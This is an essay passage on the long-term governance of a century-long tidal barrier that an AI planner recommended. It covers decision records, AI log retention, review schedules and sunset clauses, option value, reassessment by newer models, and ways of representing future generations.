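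The overseer needs enough skill to find mistakes, and the authority can test that directly. It could give reviewers 20 designs and plant a serious fault in six, such as a concrete facing that traps water. Reviewers who find only one or two of the six are not providing much oversight. A second AI system could take the same test, which would also show whether the people catch anything it misses.

### What the record should hold

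A successor who must decide whether to keep, change or abandon the barrier needs more than the forecasts and checking dates already in the approval file.

| Item | What to keep | What a successor can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected options | Each design, its costs and forecast benefits, and the reason for rejecting it | Whether another option has become better |
| Assumptions | Each figure with its source, such as a 2% yearly chance of a severe storm | Which assumption has failed |
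| Forecasts | Ranges, probabilities and dates of checks | Whether the barrier is doing what the authority expected |
| Discount rate | The rate for each calendar year, with the undiscounted sums | Whether a new rate would change the choice |
| Dissent | Each objection and the answer to it | Whether somebody foresaw the fault |
| Model version | Exact version, settings, tools and the supplier's added instructions | Which other decisions share the same weaknesses |
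| Inputs | Original surveys, tide records and requests to the planner | Whether the data or the reasoning was wrong |
| Logs | The planner's steps and every human edit or override | Who or what introduced a mistake |

Dissent is the hardest item to collect, because an engineer may not want a complaint about their boss on file for a century. The authority could record the argument immediately and seal the engineer's name for ten years.

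The planner should not write the only summary of a decision. DeBardeleben argues that the process which proposes an action should not be its sole approver and auditor. The same applies to the record of the decision, because later officials who relied only on the planner's account would not learn what it left out. A person who worked on the decision should write the summary and link each claim to the original evidence.

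A simple calculation can test whether the file is complete. Using only the file, the successor should be able to work out that the barrier's benefits are worth £2.53bn at a 3% discount rate. If they get a different answer, the predecessor may still be available to explain why.

A complete record can also be too long for an incoming official to learn from. If the planner's agents produced 50 million words of logs, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read them. The authority should still keep the logs, because an investigator with a particular question can search them.

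### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. Providers and the organisations that use such systems must also keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Member states must decide how documentation stays available to regulators if a provider goes bankrupt.

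If the planner goes on the market in early 2027, the duty to keep its documentation ends in early 2037, two years after the barrier opens. Its logs from the month of approval could lawfully be deleted before the end of 2027. A lawyer might argue that keeping logs for only six months does not suit the purpose of planning a 100-year barrier, but an authority's access to its own logs should not depend on winning that argument.

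The Act may not apply to the planner. Its high-risk category for infrastructure covers safety components used in managing and operating certain services, such as water and electricity supply, and may not include a tool that compares designs. A purely British project is outside EU law anyway. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay and simplify the high-risk rules. They would not lengthen these retention periods.

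The documentation the Act requires also describes the AI system rather than the decision. A successor could learn from it how the developer tested the planner, but not why the authority rejected higher embankments. The authority should therefore write its own retention rule into the supply contract. It needs copies of the documentation and logs in its own archive before the supplier's duty to keep them ends, and should keep them for as long as the barrier stands and anyone can still bring a claim over it.

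### Could anyone question the planner in 2067?

Anthropic has promised to store the weights of its released models. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk, but running the model 40 years later would be harder.

The weights are useless without the program that runs them, the component that splits text into pieces the model can process, and either the right chips or software that imitates them. To reproduce the planner's advice, the authority would also need the supplier's instructions and the tools and documents the planner consulted. The BBC published a digital survey of British life on laser discs in 1986, to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. By 2002 the original book was still legible, but few working machines could read the discs, and researchers had to imitate the old computer in software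 to rescue the material.

That rescue took a determined team and happened after only 16 years, but it worked. Future computers will probably be able to imitate today's chips, so the technical obstacles look surmountable if someone has kept all the parts. Permission may be the greater problem, because developers guard the weights of their best models, and Anthropic's promise gives a flood authority no right to use them. The authority could require the supplier to deposit a complete working copy with an independent custodian, who would release it if the supplier closed or withdrew the model. A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to agree to this. An authority that cares enough about keeping a working copy could choose a model with downloadable weights, even if it is somewhat less capable.

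Even if the model could still run in 2067, it would have no memory of recommending the barrier in 2027. If an engineer asked for its reasons, it would read the file and produce a plausible explanation, much as a new model would. The old model is more useful for repeating the decision under changed conditions. For example, an engineer could correct an error in the soil survey, run the model 100 times, and count how often it still recommended the barrier.

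The authority can do most of this in 2027, while the model is still in service. Suppose the planner picks the barrier in 90 of 100 runs with the original data, but in only 35 when the north bank is softer than the survey showed. Successors then know which assumption mattered most, and they can check the north bank without reviving the model. The results of a few hundred such runs, stored as plain text, are probably more useful to them than the weights. The remaining reason to keep a working copy is to answer questions that nobody thought of in 2027.

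### What nuclear waste managers assume

Managers of radioactive waste, which stays dangerous far longer than the barriers around it last, have thought hardest about successors who know nothing about it. US rules limit how far these managers may rely on institutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not let the safety case for a low-level waste site rely on institutional controls for more than 100 years after the operator hands over the site. For spent fuel and other long-lived waste, the Environmental Protection Agency's general standards call for active controls, such as guards and maintenance, for as long as practicable, but safety calculations may not count on them beyond 100 years.

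Nuclear regulators stop counting on active control after a century, so designers bury waste in a way that should keep it in place even if everyone forgets it. A tidal barrier cannot meet that standard, because it protects nobody if the gates stay open during a storm. It depends on active control for its whole 100-year life. The authority can still ask what would happen under each option if maintenance stopped in 2080. A neglected earth embankment might lose height slowly, while neglected gates might jam. If two options are otherwise close, this is a good reason to prefer the embankment, or to add a low inner wall behind the barrier.

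The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran a project from 2011 to 2018 on preserving records, knowledge and memory of buried waste. It concluded that no single method was enough and recommended combining several, including archives, markers, museums and local traditions, so that if one failed, another could survive. It also proposed a short "key information file" for general readers and a larger set of essential records for specialists. The barrier's file could follow the same pattern, with about 40 pages for every new official to read, the items in the table above for engineers, and the full logs for investigators. Copies in the city library and a national archive would preserve the file if the authority lost its own copy in an office move or a flood at its headquarters.

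People may ignore a warning even if it survives. The agency also studied the stones that Japanese coastal communities put up after past tsunamis. One in the village of Aneyoshi carries a warning not to build homes below it, and the villagers obeyed. The 2011 tsunami stopped just short of the stone. Elsewhere on the same coast, people had built below similar markers.

The US Office of Legacy Management's main job is to preserve knowledge about former nuclear sites. The Department of Energy created it in 2003 to look after these sites once clean-up had finished and the original workforce had gone. It now inspects about 100 sites and keeps their records. Former workers who claim compensation for illness still need some of those records, so staff have to find and read them, and they notice a missing box sooner than they would in a sealed archive. At Weldon Spring in Missouri, the office runs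 a visitor centre beside a mound of buried waste that people can climb. However, the office is only 23 years old, so it has existed for less than a quarter of the barrier's planned life.

A flood authority can also put its records and staff to regular use. Operators of the Thames Barrier in London close it for a test every month, and once a year they keep it closed through a high tide. A new official could run the yearly test from the written file, with the predecessor standing by.

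## Scheduling reviews and keeping decisions open to change

An official who can run the yearly gate test from a written file knows how to operate the barrier, but may never ask whether the city now needs a higher barrier. Somebody has to make sure later officials ask this while there is still time to act on the answer.

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explains why the question tends to come too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. *Social Control of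 Technological Risks* points out that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and that the same process can lock it in.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and be cheap to fix. He also wanted decision-makers to keep a wide range of alternatives available. A mistake about the barrier would take a long time to discover, so the authority has to rely on early indicators and on a design that later officials can afford to change.

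### Expiry dates, review dates and triggers

A *sunset clause* ends a power, body or decision on a set date unless somebody renews it, so it lapses if everybody forgets. A scheduled review also happens on a set date, but the decision stands if the reviewers forget or do nothing. A review trigger, such as the sea-level limit in the approval file, has no set date.

| Method | If nobody acts | What it suits | Use in the city |
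|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power or rule ends | Powers the city could safely lose | The AI system's permission to assess building applications behind the barrier |
| Scheduled review | The decision continues | Slow changes that nobody thought to measure | A fresh look at the whole flood plan |
| Review trigger | The decision continues until the event occurs, then somebody must reconsider it | Known dangers that somebody can measure | Sea level, gate failures, the number of homes behind the barrier |

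The duty to close the gates should never have an expiry date, because the city would flood if officials forgot to renew it. The AI system's permission to assess building applications can have one, because if it lapses, planners go back to reading the applications themselves, which is slow but safe.

If each official serves exactly five years, a review every ten years would leave half of them without one. A review every five years gives each official one, and the review should fall in the middle of the term, when the official knows the job and still has time to act.

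### Sunset reviews in American states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Texas has one of the longest-running systems. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law sets a date for an agency to end, usually 12 years after its last renewal. The agency first evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff investigate and publish a report. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. Unless the legislature passes a bill to keep the agency, it has up to a year to close down.

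The commission has 134 bodies on its schedule and reviews about 22 every two years. In 603 reviews since 1977, Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes and consolidated another 54. Reviews more often change an agency than end it, and the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's proposed changes to the law since 2001. In 2019, for example, the legislature cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. Those laws had hardly changed since 1935, although Texas had been running sunset reviews for four decades.

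Even abolishing an agency may change little. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's Lottery Commission expire after reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions, but the lottery moved to another department, with a new expiry date in 2029.

The reviews are cheap compared with what they are supposed to save. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) cites a Nevada study that put their cost in Texas at about $28.6m over 27 years, or roughly $1m a year. The commission claims $1.1bn in savings and extra revenue since 1985, which it calculates as $17 for every dollar it has received. But much of that total rests on forecasts. The $135m the commission expects from its latest round depends on the prison service placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster over the next five years.

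Reviews in other states have achieved less. Baugus and Bose counted 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014, and 104 of them (21%) ended a board or law. Ohio accounted for 79 of those because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share is 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended no boards or laws in the years studied.

Several states suspended or repealed their sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. Baugus and Bose list five states that had repealed theirs by 2010, including Mississippi and North Carolina, and Florida repealed its law in 2011. One likely reason is that a review can take from several hundred to several thousand hours, while the agencies that are easiest to end are ended early. Common Cause, a campaign group, counted 271 boards and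 agencies that states had ended by 1982. A later count by the political scientist Richard Kearney reached only 325 by January 1989.

The effect of sunset laws on whole states is unclear. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with these laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference could easily be chance. A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt is far more positive. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, sunset laws are associated with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which is hard to believe of a law that mostly reorganises agencies. The estimate is also much smaller when the researchers leave out states without a good match for comparison. Their finding that gains taper off after about five years is more plausible, since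 it fits the early rush of closures.

### Routine renewals, lobbying and accidental lapses

Quandt suggests that agencies learned to survive reviews, and the reviews then became routine. In this view, expiry dates work better when legislators have to vote for each renewal and might refuse. An authority could adopt a version of this by making the official who wants to keep a power argue for it from scratch, with figures from the past five years, instead of asking reviewers to find a reason to end it.

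Each renewal also gives interest groups an opportunity. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think-tank that wants smaller government, complains that these groups use sunset bills to expand agencies, because legislators feel they must pass the bills. The US tax credit for research began in 1981 as a temporary measure, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies similarly had a reason to lobby before each extension. If the city's limit on building behind the barrier came up for renewal every five years, housebuilders would attend every hearing, but the people whom a flood would harm in 2080 could not.

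Useful protections can also lapse when almost everyone wants to keep them. In July 2023 the US government lost its power to enforce anti-terrorism rules at high-risk chemical plants. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the Senate left for its summer break.

These failures call for different defaults. A safety rule should stay in force until somebody votes to end it, but a power the city gives an AI system should expire unless somebody votes to renew it. Where a safety rule must have an expiry date, the law can at least bring back the previous rule when the new one lapses, so that a missed vote does not leave the city without a rule.

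### Expiry and review in AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later, but the state legislature extended it to July 2027. A short term suits a law about a fast-changing technology, although one year gives legislators little evidence about effects that appear slowly.

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on scheduled reviews. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to reconsider the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission's power to amend certain parts of the Act lasts five years, but renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Automatic renewal protects against accidental lapses and makes routine renewal almost certain.

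Texas has added AI to its sunset reviews. The Sunset Advisory Commission now asks whether an agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them, and how they affect its ability to do its job. This is useful, but 12 years is a long time between reviews. If models stay in service for 12 to 29 months, an agency could go through five to twelve of them in that time.

None of these provisions requires anyone to reopen a particular decision that an AI system helped make. A regulator could review the AI Act every four years until 2135 without looking at the barrier, so the authority has to write a duty to revisit the decision into its own plan.

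### A flood plan in stages

London's flood defences show how a staged plan works. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, leaves the largest choice open for decades. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out the stages. Until 2035 the agency and its partners maintain the existing defences and plan upgrades. Between 2035 and 2050 they raise defences and decide what to do with the Thames Barrier. The chosen option must be working by 2070.

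The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The 2021 review covered ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021).

The plan's limit on Thames Barrier closures works much like a review trigger. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, explain that the barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because engineers need time to maintain it between closures. They simulated many combinations of sea-level rise, tides, storm surges and river flow to estimate when closures would reach that limit. Higher walls upstream reduce the number of closures, because operators can then let higher tides through. The simulations led the agency to bring forward the deadline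 for raising those walls from 2065 to 2050.

*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the Environment Agency moved the deadline for deciding the Thames Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency originally favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 all the options had become closer in costs and benefits, so it kept them all open. It also cut its forecast of lost tidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

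An early review of the Thames Estuary plan would not have been enough on its own. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Environment Agency's summary of its first five-year review, reported that the sea was rising only slightly faster than the plan had assumed and that a much faster rise was unlikely. Seven years later, the agency moved a major deadline by 15 years.

Even the new dates may be too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it closes more often than they expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20bn and could take up to 30 years to build. If it did take 30 years, work would have to start by 2030, ten years before the current deadline for choosing an option, to finish by 2060. The existing barrier opened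 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

A trigger therefore has to allow for the time it takes to respond. Suppose the city's barrier is safe until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and raising the barrier takes 12 years, including planning. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, it will gain another 12 cm during the work, so the trigger should be set at 38 cm. The authority should use the average sea level over several years, so that one unusual year does not set off the trigger. It should also name the post that must respond and set a deadline, because a trigger that requires only "a review" may lead to a report but no action. For example, the chief engineer might have 12 months to submit a design and a funding request, or publish reasons for doing neither.

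The Dutch government reviews its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water, every six years. The second review ran from mid-2023 to September 2026, about half of that cycle. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, by the regional water board HHNK, describes how reviewers sorted earlier choices into four groups: those that still hold, those that could be improved, those that need adjusting, and those for which the country should prepare alternatives. These categories give more useful guidance than a vote to keep or scrap the plan.

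The review recommended starting preparations now to replace the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, which opened in 1997. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the commissioner in charge also wants spending on water and climate protection to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, though the government may not agree to pay for this. In Britain, the Thames plan's advisory group asked ministers for long-term funding and for the plan to have legal status in land-use planning, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. Reviewers in both countries have changed dates and priorities, but neither plan has reached its most expensive step.

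### What flexibility is worth

Keeping a decision open usually means giving something up, and the authority can estimate how much it should give up. *Option value* is the extra value a choice has because people can change it after learning more.

Suppose the £2bn barrier is high enough for any likely rise in sea level. A lower one costs £1.5bn, and the city can raise it in year 30 for another £2bn. If the city does need to raise it, the two stages cost £3.5bn in all, which looks like a bad bargain. But the second payment comes late and may never be necessary. At the 3% discount rate used for the barrier so far, £2bn in year 30 has a present value of £824m. If *p* is the chance that the city will need to raise the barrier, then

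expected cost of the lower barrier = £1.5bn + *p* × £824m

This is less than £2bn if *p* is below about 61%. At 40%, the expected cost is £1.83bn, a saving of £170m. If the £1.5bn design lacked the stronger foundations needed for raising it later, the authority could spend up to £170m on them before the expected cost exceeded £2bn.

The calculation assumes that later officials will raise the barrier when they should. By year 30 the city will be on its sixth or seventh official, who may prefer to spend £2bn on something voters can see. Suppose officials fail to act one time in five when the barrier needs raising, and let *D* be the present value of the resulting flood damage. With *p* at 40%, there is a 32% chance that the city pays to raise the barrier and an 8% chance that it suffers the damage:

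expected cost = £1.5bn + 0.32 × £824m + 0.08 × *D*

This reaches £2bn when *D* is about £3bn, and the lower barrier then has no advantage. The more damage a failure would cause, the more reliable the successors have to be.

| Flood damage if nobody raises the barrier (present value) | Highest failure rate at which the lower barrier is still cheaper |
|---|---|
| £2bn | 36% |
| £3bn | 20% |
| £5bn | 10% |
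| £10bn | 5% |

If the unraised barrier could not stop a severe storm after year 30, a 6% yearly chance of a £4bn flood over the following 70 years would cause damage of about £3bn in present value. At the original 2%, the damage would be only £960m, and the lower barrier would be cheaper even if nobody ever raised it. But the city would need a higher barrier because floods had become more likely, so 2% is too low an estimate of the risk in those years.

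Nobody has a good estimate of how often successors fail to carry out the later stages of such plans. The Thames plan is only 14 years old. An authority that cannot justify an estimate below the failure rate in the table should build high at the start.

It can also make failure less likely, but saving up the whole cost in advance would tie up more money than building high. At a safe return of 2% after inflation, the city would have to set aside £1.1bn now to have £2bn in year 30, on top of the £1.5bn for the barrier, though it would get the fund back if it never needed it. Depositing just the £500m saved on construction would produce about £906m, less than half the bill. A cheaper precaution is to keep the land beside the barrier clear and pay for the design of the higher version in advance, so that a later official only has to find the money.

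Postponing the entire barrier by a year saves about £58m in present value on a £2bn project, but exposes the city to about £78m of expected damage. Waiting therefore costs roughly £19m a year, or slightly less because the barrier would also last a year longer. A year's delay would be worth that cost if it were spent drilling boreholes on the north bank and the drilling had a 10% chance of preventing a £500m mistake, but not if it were spent waiting for a severe storm, which has only a 2% chance of occurring in that time.

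### Letting a newer AI reassess the decision

The planner that recommended the barrier in 2027 will probably have had three to eight successors by the time it opens in 2035. A newer model could read the entire file and repeat the analysis in an afternoon, at much less cost than a panel of engineers, and might well find something everyone missed.

Agreement between the two models, like agreement between two forecasting panels, is weaker evidence if they share sources, and the newer model may even have been trained on text that the older one wrote. Suppose a reviewer with an independent background would find 80% of the planner's serious faults. If half of those faults come from material that both models were trained on, and the newer model misses all of that half, it will find only 40%. The authority can reduce the overlap by choosing a model from another developer, giving it the original surveys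 and withholding the first recommendation.

When the models disagree, the authority needs to know whether conditions have changed or only the model has. It can run the newer model twice, once with the 2027 data and once with current data. If the model recommends the barrier on the old data but rejects it on the new, engineers can look for what changed, such as faster sea-level rise. If it rejects the barrier on both, the disagreement more likely comes from a different assumption or method. Hindsight could also explain that result, as it can in a backtest.

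Frequent reassessment can also lead to needless changes of plan. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of recommending a different defence for no good reason. With six successors before 2035, there is a 47% chance that at least one will do so. A city that switched each time might never finish a barrier, and nobody could safely plan a home or business around its defences.

The comparison should also start from the project's current state. In 2027 the barrier's benefits exceed its cost by £530m, so a rival scheme with a net benefit of £700m would be better. Suppose that by 2030 the city has spent £400m that it cannot recover. Finishing the barrier now costs £1.6bn and still yields benefits of about £2.53bn, a net gain of £930m. Finishing it is now better than switching to the rival scheme, even if the newer model's estimates are right and the rival was the better choice in 2027.

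The authority could therefore ask for a reassessment of the barrier by a newer model at each five-year review and whenever a trigger fires, but not every time a developer releases a new model. If the new assessment differed from the original one, engineers would investigate, and construction would continue unless they found a danger. A discovery that the original planner systematically underestimated storms should trigger a reassessment in every city that used the planner, without waiting for the next five-year review.

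## Giving people not yet born a say

Most of the people who will depend on the barrier cannot attend its early reviews because they will not have been born. Suppose the city's population stays constant, nobody moves in or out, ages are evenly spread and everyone lives to exactly 80. People born after the official signs in 2027 would then account for about 68% of the total years residents spend living behind the barrier between 2035 and 2135, while people old enough to vote in 2027 would account for only 18%.

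### The argument for a representative

The usual argument for giving future people a say is that today's decisions affect them, sometimes irreversibly, yet they cannot consent to those decisions or vote on them. If people should have a voice in the decisions that bind them, someone alive now should speak for those not yet born.

Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, explains why ordinary democracy does not already give people not yet born a say. Voters tend to prefer early benefits, leaders want results before their terms end, and older people are numerous enough to win policies that favour them. Voters care about their children and grandchildren, but this concern weakens with each generation. Thompson calls the resulting bias *presentism*. One benefit of this bias is that democracies are less likely than other governments to sacrifice living people for a distant utopia.

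The premise about having a voice is the easiest to dispute. A country's trade policy affects foreigners, but few people think foreigners should therefore get to vote on it. A weaker premise is enough for the barrier: before officials impose a serious and lasting risk on people, they should hear the case against it. That supports a right to be heard but not to decide.

### Nobody can appoint or dismiss the representative

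Unlike voters with an ordinary representative, people born in 2090 cannot remove someone who claimed to speak for them in 2030. That person might work for a construction firm that wants the contract.

Some reformers would hold elections for seats reserved for representatives of future generations. Thompson discusses two plans for filling these seats, one giving a second vote to members of environmental groups and the other giving it to every citizen. The first plan abandons equal voting, and the second requires the government to decide which candidates actually represent the future. Thompson prefers an independent post whose holder has written duties instead of constituents. *Who should represent future generations in climate planning?* (2022) proposes choosing representatives by criteria that future people could hypothetically accept.

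Neither proposal gives future people any control. Small children do not choose their guardians either, but a court can remove a guardian who neglects them. A court or parliament could likewise dismiss a representative who missed reviews or took money from a contractor. It would struggle to judge whether the representative had argued for what future people would want, which is another reason to let the representative speak on decisions but not veto them.

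### Nobody knows what they will want

Thompson accepts that people today cannot know whether distant generations will want national parks, but some wishes are easier to predict. He quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought our descendants were unlikely to want skin cancer, soil erosion or the flooding of low-lying land.

A representative can therefore say with confidence that the residents of 2110 will want to be safe from floods, but with much less confidence whether they would rather live behind a high barrier or live uphill and have the marshes back. The more a representative's claim depends on those residents' tastes, the less weight the authority should give it.

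### Today's choices decide who will exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a stranger difficulty, the *non-identity problem*. Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived at a slightly different time, someone else would have been born. The barrier, like the new bus timetable, will change who meets whom and when they have children. Almost nobody living in the city in 2110 would have existed if officials had chosen differently in 2027.

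Suppose officials reject the barrier and a flood destroys a woman's home in 2110. If they had built the barrier, she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, their decision has not left her worse off. If a choice can be bad only when it is bad for someone, it is hard to see how the officials wronged her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the main replies. A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that such choices are not wrong. Others argue that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off, or that the fault lies in the decision-makers' attitudes. Many drop the idea that a bad choice must be bad for someone, and compare how well people live in each possible future, whoever they are. But adding up everyone's wellbeing can rank a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes,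 which Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. A narrower principle avoids this by applying only where better-off people would take the place of worse-off people one for one.

The narrower principle is enough to cover the barrier if about as many people would live in the region with or without it. Someone who rejects all of these replies must still count the people alive in 2027, who account for the other 32% of the years lived behind the barrier. The problem also does not arise for decisions made after a person's conception. An official who cuts gate maintenance in 2109, for example, endangers people who already exist. So the representative can still object to a dangerous plan, but should speak for whoever will live in the city, not for particular victims of the 2027 decision.

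### Protecting the power to decide

Thompson proposes that present citizens act as trustees of the democratic process, preserving later citizens' ability to decide for themselves rather than guessing what they will want. In the less demanding version, each generation leaves its successors at least as much control over collective decisions as it has. In the more demanding version, it leaves them as much control as it can without reducing its own. Neither version depends on who those successors will be.

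An independent commission or an assembly of randomly chosen citizens could do this work. Thompson speculates that the trustees could suspend a measure that threatened later citizens' control, until a court reviewed it. They could also demand a *posterity impact statement*, in which the government would have to show that nothing less restrictive could achieve its aim at reasonable cost.

This would be a useful check on a council that wanted to hand its planning powers to an AI system permanently. The council would have to explain how a later council could take the powers back, and who would still know how to use them.

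The proposal is less helpful on how high to build the barrier, because a city can have excellent elections and still flood. Residents in 2060 would arguably have little control over flood defence if earlier councils had built on the land needed to enlarge the barrier. But almost any loss reduces people's choices, so if all such losses count, the trustees would have to judge future people's welfare in general, which Thompson wanted to avoid.

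### Four institutions and how long they lasted

Several countries have created bodies to speak for the future.

| Institution | Power | Money and independence | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | Reviews public bodies, which must respond but need not comply | £1.6m a year, controlled by ministers | Since 2016 |
| Finland: Committee for the Future | Members of parliament examine long-term policy but cannot block it | Part of parliament | Since 1993 |
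| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | Could delay legislation | Part of parliament | One term, 2001 to 2006 |
| Hungary: ombudsman for future generations | Could investigate complaints and go to court | Elected by parliament, with a separate office until the end of 2011 | 2008 to 2011, then a deputy to the general ombudsman with weaker powers |

If the city created a body in 2027 and it lasted as long as Israel's, it would close in 2032, three years before the barrier opened. Hungary's ombudsman kept its original form for even less time.

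The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) reports that academics told a Welsh parliamentary inquiry that the Israeli commission's considerable powers had led to its end. Hungary's case is less clear, because the country adopted a new constitution and merged several ombudsmen at the same time. Four cases cannot prove that weak bodies last longer. Still, anyone who gives such a body the power to obstruct a government should expect the government to try to abolish the body.

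Wales has the best-documented record. The Commissioner is supposed to guide a public sector that spends almost £30bn a year, nearly 19,000 times the office's budget. The office's strongest power is to formally review a public body, and Commissioners have done so only twice. The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, told the committee that threatening a review had sometimes been enough. Reviews are expensive, and new accounting rules prevent the present Commissioner, Derek Walker, from saving up for them.

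In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found that the law creating the post of Future Generations Commissioner was influencing long-term planning but not producing the system-wide change its makers intended. Commissioner Walker made 50 recommendations that year. His report *A year of impact powering change* counts more than half of them as accepted or adopted. Ministers rejected one of the most important, a proposal to reserve money for preventing problems.

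The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee concluded in March 2026 that progress had been slow and mixed. Its witnesses were fairly evenly divided over tougher enforcement. The committee recommended that the government consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges and having parliament, rather than ministers, appoint and fund the post. A new government took office after the May election, and Walker planned to ask it for a fresh response to the 2025 recommendations by 1 November.

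All 13 of Wales's Public Services Boards, which bring together local public bodies, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the 2025 report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). These assessments bear directly on floods but don't themselves protect anyone from them, and the Commissioner's influence is hard to separate from other causes. In 2019, for example, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that Howe had opposed, but it also cited the cost.

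### What the UN and the EU require

UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, so advocates for future people cannot use it to force a government to act.

The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) is similarly gentle. The Commission promises to publish guidance on long-term policymaking, compile an index of fairness between generations, and report on progress in early 2028. It also supports developing an AI tool to analyse policies' future effects. But it only "invites" the EU's other institutions to consider the issue and encourages member states to keep thinking about the long term. *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026), by the campaign group The Good Lobby, welcomes the aims but criticises the lack of concrete measures.

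Much of the strategy concerns people already alive, through policies on housing, jobs and loneliness. The Commission will also keep checking how its main proposals affect young people, but someone aged 16 in 2026 would be 100 in 2110. An authority in an EU country could approve the barrier without breaching either document, even if nobody had spoken for the residents of 2110.

### Speaking as a resident of 2050

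Japanese researchers have tried asking living people to speak as future residents, an approach that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo calls *Future Design*. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* describes the first laboratory test, which Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017. Each group of three people stood for one generation and had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and one that was better for later groups. The second option was chosen by 60% of groups when one member represented the future, compared with 28% when nobody did.

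The RSA's *Future Forebearers* (2021) reports on later versions of the experiment. The sustainable option received 85% of choices when everyone played a future person and the groups decided over several rounds. It received the same share when nobody played a role but participants had to explain their decision to the next generation. The researchers changed the scenarios between experiments, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, requiring people to explain their decisions may work about as well as role-play, and it is easier to add to an ordinary council meeting.

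The town of Yahaba, with about 27,000 people, has used the approach on real plans. *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2019) describes three sessions in 2017 on the town's public housing and facilities in 2050. The organisers invited 1,000 randomly chosen residents and took the first 26 who accepted. Participants first debated as themselves. A month later they put on festival coats and imagined they had travelled to 2050 without ageing. In the last session they chose their own viewpoint, but had to justify their proposals and give advice to the next generation.

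Questionnaires and worksheets showed a clear shift in perspective, and many participants came to hold both viewpoints at once. Yahaba later used Future Design for its main town plan in 2019, according to Osaka University.

The 2017 study was small, and its volunteers may have cared more about the future than their neighbours. Everyone played the future role after debating as themselves, so the change might partly come from a second month of thinking about housing. It is also less surprising that participants defended the interests of 2050, because the organisers had told them to.

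Role-play can make people care more about the future, but it does not help them predict it. A resident who imagines living in 2085 knows no more about that year's storms than anyone else in the room. Future Design is therefore more useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable than for estimating the risk.

### Could a language model stand in?

A language model could play a resident of 2110 at every meeting for very little money. The closest evidence is *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which models voted on behalf of living people according to those people's long-term interests.

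GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models then voted for each person in two ways. As a *delegate*, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a *trustee*, it estimated which vote would serve the person best. In one version of the trustee test, the model scored the person's wellbeing from 0 to 100 in each of the next six five-year periods, once for a yes vote and once for a no vote. The researchers combined the six scores for each vote:

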